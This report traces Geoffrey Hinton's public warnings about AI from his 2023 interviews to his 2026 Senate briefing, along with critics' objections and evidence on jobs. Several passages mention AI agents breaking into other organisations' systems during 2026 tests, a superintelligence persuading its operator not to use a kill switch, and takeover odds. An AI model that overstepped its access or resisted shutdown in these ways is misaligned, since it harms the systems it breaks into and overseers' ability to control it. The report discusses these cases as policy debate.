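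The Danish averages could hide losses among the youngest workers, and the surveys ended in 2024, when chatbots mostly helped with single tasks. Only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers as higher pay, which bears on Hinton's point about who gains. Someone who saved 3% of their time got a rise of at most about 0.2%. Employers presumably got some of the rest, but Humlum and Vestergaard did not show that it made anyone rich.

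Hinton became gloomier during 2025. That September, Fortune reported his prediction that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing "massive unemployment" and a huge rise in profits. Some weeks later, according to Ma (2025), he said that the obvious way to make money from AI investments, apart from charging for chatbots, was to replace workers with something cheaper.

No mass unemployment had appeared by the end of 2026. The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, compared with 3.7% in May 2023. But hiring had stalled, and employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*.

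Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs in the United States from May 2023 through October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals in a normal month. Goldman saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, though laid-off graphic designers are unlikely to get those jobs.

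The layoff count depends on what companies choose to say. An executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the firm more efficient. Another may replace staff with software and call it a restructuring to avoid bad publicity. The count also omits anyone who was never hired, and if Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen are right, those are the people AI has affected most.

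## The interview's place in Hinton's public campaign

Hinton began warning about AI shortly before he left Google and was still doing so at the end of 2026. If the interview on *The Current* took place in May 2023, it came during the busiest period of his campaign, when he was explaining his change of mind to many news outlets.

| Date in 2023 | Outlet or event | Interviewer or format |
|---|---|---|
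| March 25 | CBS | Brook Silva-Braga, television |
| May 1 | *New York Times* | Cade Metz, newspaper |
| May 2 | CNN | Jake Tapper, television |
| May 2 | *The World* | Marco Werman, public radio |
| May 3 | EmTech Digital | Conference talk |
| May 3 | *As It Happens*, CBC | Nil Köksal, public radio |
| May 5 | *PBS News Hour* | Geoff Bennett, television |
| May 9 | PBS | Hari Sreenivasan, television |
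| May, day unconfirmed | *The Current*, CBC | Matt Galloway, public radio |
| May 27 | NPR | Bobby Allyn, public radio |
| May 30 | Statement on AI Risk | Signature |
| June 28 | Collision, Toronto | Nicholas Thompson, on stage |
| October 8 | *60 Minutes*, CBS | Scott Pelley, television |

Galloway almost certainly spoke to Hinton after the *Times* story, because until then Hinton was holding back to avoid embarrassing Google. The conversation probably came before the Statement on AI Risk, since *The Current* airs only on weekdays and only two weekdays remained in May when the statement was released.

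### What changed from one outlet to the next

Hinton was more guarded in the interview that CBS (2023) broadcast in March, while he still worked for Google. He told Silva-Braga it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, but did not elaborate. Five weeks later he told Tapper that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle", as Korn reported, which helps explain why people call him a whistleblower.

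After that his core argument hardly changed, but his confidence varied. Fast Company Middle East's *‘Godfather of AI’ quit Google to speak freely of the dangers*, an Associated Press story, quotes him telling the BBC that chatbots were not more intelligent than people "as far as I can tell", though they soon might be. On CNN that week, he said they were already "getting smarter than us". At EmTech he said AI might keep people around for a while "to keep the power stations running", according to WebJosh's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*. In September he told Toronto Life that if machines wanted control, resisting them would be "hopeless". But his main message on *60 Minutes* a few weeks later was "enormous uncertainty", and he said he had no regrets, as U of T News' *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* (2023) reported.

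These swings probably came as much from the questions and the editing as from any change in his views. At 150 words a minute, two speakers can say a total of 750 words in a five-minute television segment and 3,000 in a 20-minute radio interview. A short segment tends to include the alarming sentence without the argument behind it. Hinton gave his airport example on PBS only because Bennett asked about sentience, and a long interview leaves time for several questions like that. Galloway could also have asked about Canada, where Parliament was considering Bill C-27, which contained the country's first general law on AI. American interviewers had little reason to raise it.

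Unlike a long interview, the Statement on AI Risk was only one sentence long. In it, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed first, followed by Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. Two months earlier, Hinton had refused to sign the pause letter, which did propose a remedy.

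By the Collision conference in June, Hinton had sorted the dangers of AI into six: bias and discrimination, unemployment, online echo chambers, fake news, battle robots and existential risk. He was also more positive about the technology than most coverage of him in May had suggested. Hemmadi (2023), in *Existential risk of AI is 'not just science fiction'*, quotes him as saying that progress in AI "is inevitable, and is probably good". But when Thompson asked whether humans could do anything that a future language model could not, Hinton said "No", according to CTV News.

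### The late convert and the harms of the present

Some people who had given similar warnings for years were understandably annoyed by the attention Hinton got. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, told Toronto Life that a year earlier "people would think you were insane" for raising the subject. David Duvenaud, a Toronto colleague of Hinton's who had moved into AI safety two years before, had worried that the move would hurt his students' chances of getting hired. The idea was much older. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some point.

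But Hinton's lateness was part of the reason people listened. The computer scientist Jeff Clune pointed out in the same profile that people rarely change sides in this debate, let alone the most influential person in the field. Someone who has always expected disaster gives listeners little new information by predicting it again. Hinton had believed the opposite for 50 years, so his change of mind was a reason to examine the argument, though not to accept it unexamined.

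The more serious complaint was that Hinton had passed over earlier warnings about AI and the people who made them. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's team on the ethics of AI, had warned about bias and about large language models, and both lost their jobs there in the winter of 2020–21. Hinton said on CNN that their concerns were less existentially serious than the prospect of machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former organiser of staff protests at Google, replied in Fast Company that she was disappointed he had not stood up for them when it was risky to do so. She also said that AI was already harming women, Black people and workers in insecure jobs, that these harms were existential for the people suffering them, and that the real danger was the corporations that controlled the technology.

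Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, made the point more mildly in the Fast Company Middle East article. She wanted people to ask "whose needs are being put front and center" in discussions of risk, because AI was making existing inequality worse.

At Collision, Hinton accepted that bias was a current problem but called it "relatively easy to fix compared to all the other things". Hemmadi reported that Hinton thought the aim should be a system much less biased than whatever it replaces, since engineers can analyse and correct one trained on skewed data. Suppose a bank's loan officers wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy white applicants and 20% of creditworthy Black ones. A model that wrongly rejects 10% and 14% meets Hinton's aim, and 60 more of every 1,000 creditworthy Black applicants get loans.

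That is a sensible standard for an engineer, but it doesn't address Whittaker's objection, which was about who holds the power. The bank decides whether to measure the bias at all, and if many banks buy the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects has nowhere else to go. Hinton was not indifferent to this. He had said in March that for-profit companies should not decide what is true, but on CNN he made it sound as if the two sets of concerns were in competition.

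Nick Frosst, Hinton's first employee at Google's AI laboratory in Toronto and later a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, also thought talk of extinction was crowding out other subjects. He told Toronto Life that for anyone who believes AI might soon kill everybody, "it's really hard to talk about anything else", and he wanted governments to think about jobs instead. He also said that language models "don't have the potential to go rogue", a claim that the break-ins during the 2026 tests have made very hard to defend.

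Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and present harms still worried them more. This is good evidence about ordinary readers, but much weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money to divide.

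### Public and political attention

Within months of the interviews, Hinton had received more than a thousand interview requests, according to Toronto Life. The mother of a 17-year-old in Oxfordshire wrote to him that her daughter had not slept for four days after reading everything he had said. He replied that the future was very uncertain and that, given what he believed, "it would be irresponsible not to speak out".

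Hinton's effect on public opinion is much harder to show. The share of American adults who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Hinton gave his interviews between the two surveys, but the same period included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and most people's first encounter with a chatbot. Hemmadi credits the *New York Times* interview with bringing existential risk into the mainstream. If that is right, the broadcasts that followed, including Galloway's, mostly spread a story that was already in the news.

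Hinton's access to politicians is easier to document. Toronto Life reports that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, talked with him for two and a half hours over dinner, and that the meeting partly informed a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. This is probably the best example of his direct influence in 2023, though the effect was modest. The government hoped to make the rules binding through Bill C-27, which it had introduced before Hinton spoke out, but the bill died in January 2025.

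The profile's other examples are weaker. According to the profile, Hinton had a call in early May with Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission, and the Commission later put AI safeguards into its data protection regulation. This looks like a confusion with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. Hinton also advised a dozen of the British prime minister's staff to consider a universal basic income, which Britain did not adopt. The White House told him about voluntary safety commitments before it told Congress, but the companies had already agreed to them by then.

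At an event in Toronto in late 2023, Hinton said he was "quite optimistic that people are listening", according to the Ottawa Business Journal.

### From warnings to proposals

In May 2023 Hinton had little to propose beyond more research and penalties for fakes. That October he and 23 other experts published a letter calling on AI companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and ethics, and on governments to keep a register of large systems, make companies report dangerous behaviour and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI had come closest to the spending target that summer, when it promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team co-led by Sutskever, but it dissolved the team in May 2024. The next month, in an interview with BNN Bloomberg (2024), Hinton was still urging the industry to set aside vast sums.

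Hinton shared the Nobel Prize with John Hopfield in October 2024 for his early research on neural networks. The prize gave his warnings about AI a new audience, though it was not an endorsement of them. In its coverage of the prize, Fortune (2024) quoted his earlier remark about Machiavelli, which he had repeated on *60 Minutes*. At the Nobel banquet in December, he warned that companies seeking short-term profits would not put safety first.

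In August 2025, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people even after it became more intelligent than them. The idea came from his example of a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to build such an AI. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, disliked the framing and preferred to talk about AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

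Two months later he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. This was a change in his position, because he had objected to the 2023 pause by arguing that China would carry on, and that objection applies at least as strongly to a ban.

His most persistent political contact has been Senator Bernie Sanders, with whom he had discussed fake videos in 2023. In November 2025 they appeared together at Georgetown University to warn about unemployment and the lack of regulation (Combs, 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*). On September 16, 2026, Hinton addressed a private briefing for senators led by Sanders. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists two other speakers: Tegmark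 and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton said afterwards that there was perhaps a year left to set limits, according to HuffPost Greece. A machine-written summary on the same page adds that he proposed a law requiring off switches in advanced models and that Senator Rand Paul objected over its possible effect on innovation.

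A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal AI agency (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The timing suggests a link, but Congress was already alarmed. Several days before Hinton arrived, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) had traced the mood to warnings from Anthropic insiders. By the end of the month, bipartisan talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Hinton did not overrate the briefing either, noting that the senators who came were the ones who already cared about the risks.

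He made that remark on October 6, in a 55-minute interview with Nayeema Raza on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), a Chinese summary, gives the fullest account of his current proposals. He wanted governments to treat the most advanced AI like a new drug. A company could release a model only after it had gathered evidence that the model was safe and independent experts had assessed that evidence. Companies now release models first and fix problems later, so the proposal would shift the burden of proof onto them.

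The comparison with drugs has a gap, because a check before release would have come too late to stop the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Hinton seems aware of this, since he told Raza that a model stored in a file does nothing and that the danger starts when the company runs it. American drug companies also need clearance before they test a new drug on people, so a closer copy of the drug system would cover testing too.

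Hinton doubted that an off switch would be enough. In 2023 he had told Toronto Life that a superintelligent machine would "convince the guy with the kill switch not to pull it", so a law requiring one would help mainly with weaker systems. For stronger ones, he still wanted AI that cares about people, and he now had a rough idea of how to train it. Models currently learn from human writing, including its lies and cruelty, and developers try to correct the results afterwards. Hinton suggested training a model mostly on examples of good behaviour first and adding the bad ones later, since a child raised among liars does not become honest just because its parents demand it. He did not claim to know that this would work.

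Hinton told Raza that AI could not and should not simply stop, and compared regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake. By early November he sounded less sure that the technology had been worth it. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* (2026) quotes him in its headline and reports his fear that governments would regulate AI properly only after a serious incident.

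On November 9–11 he hosted the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety, in Toronto. His own argument had barely changed since 2023. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as saying that there are "not many examples in nature" of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, which is almost exactly what he told Tapper. He left the main lectures to Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports Christiano as saying that if development continued as fast as possible, a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". In May 2023 Hinton had declined to put any date on a takeover.
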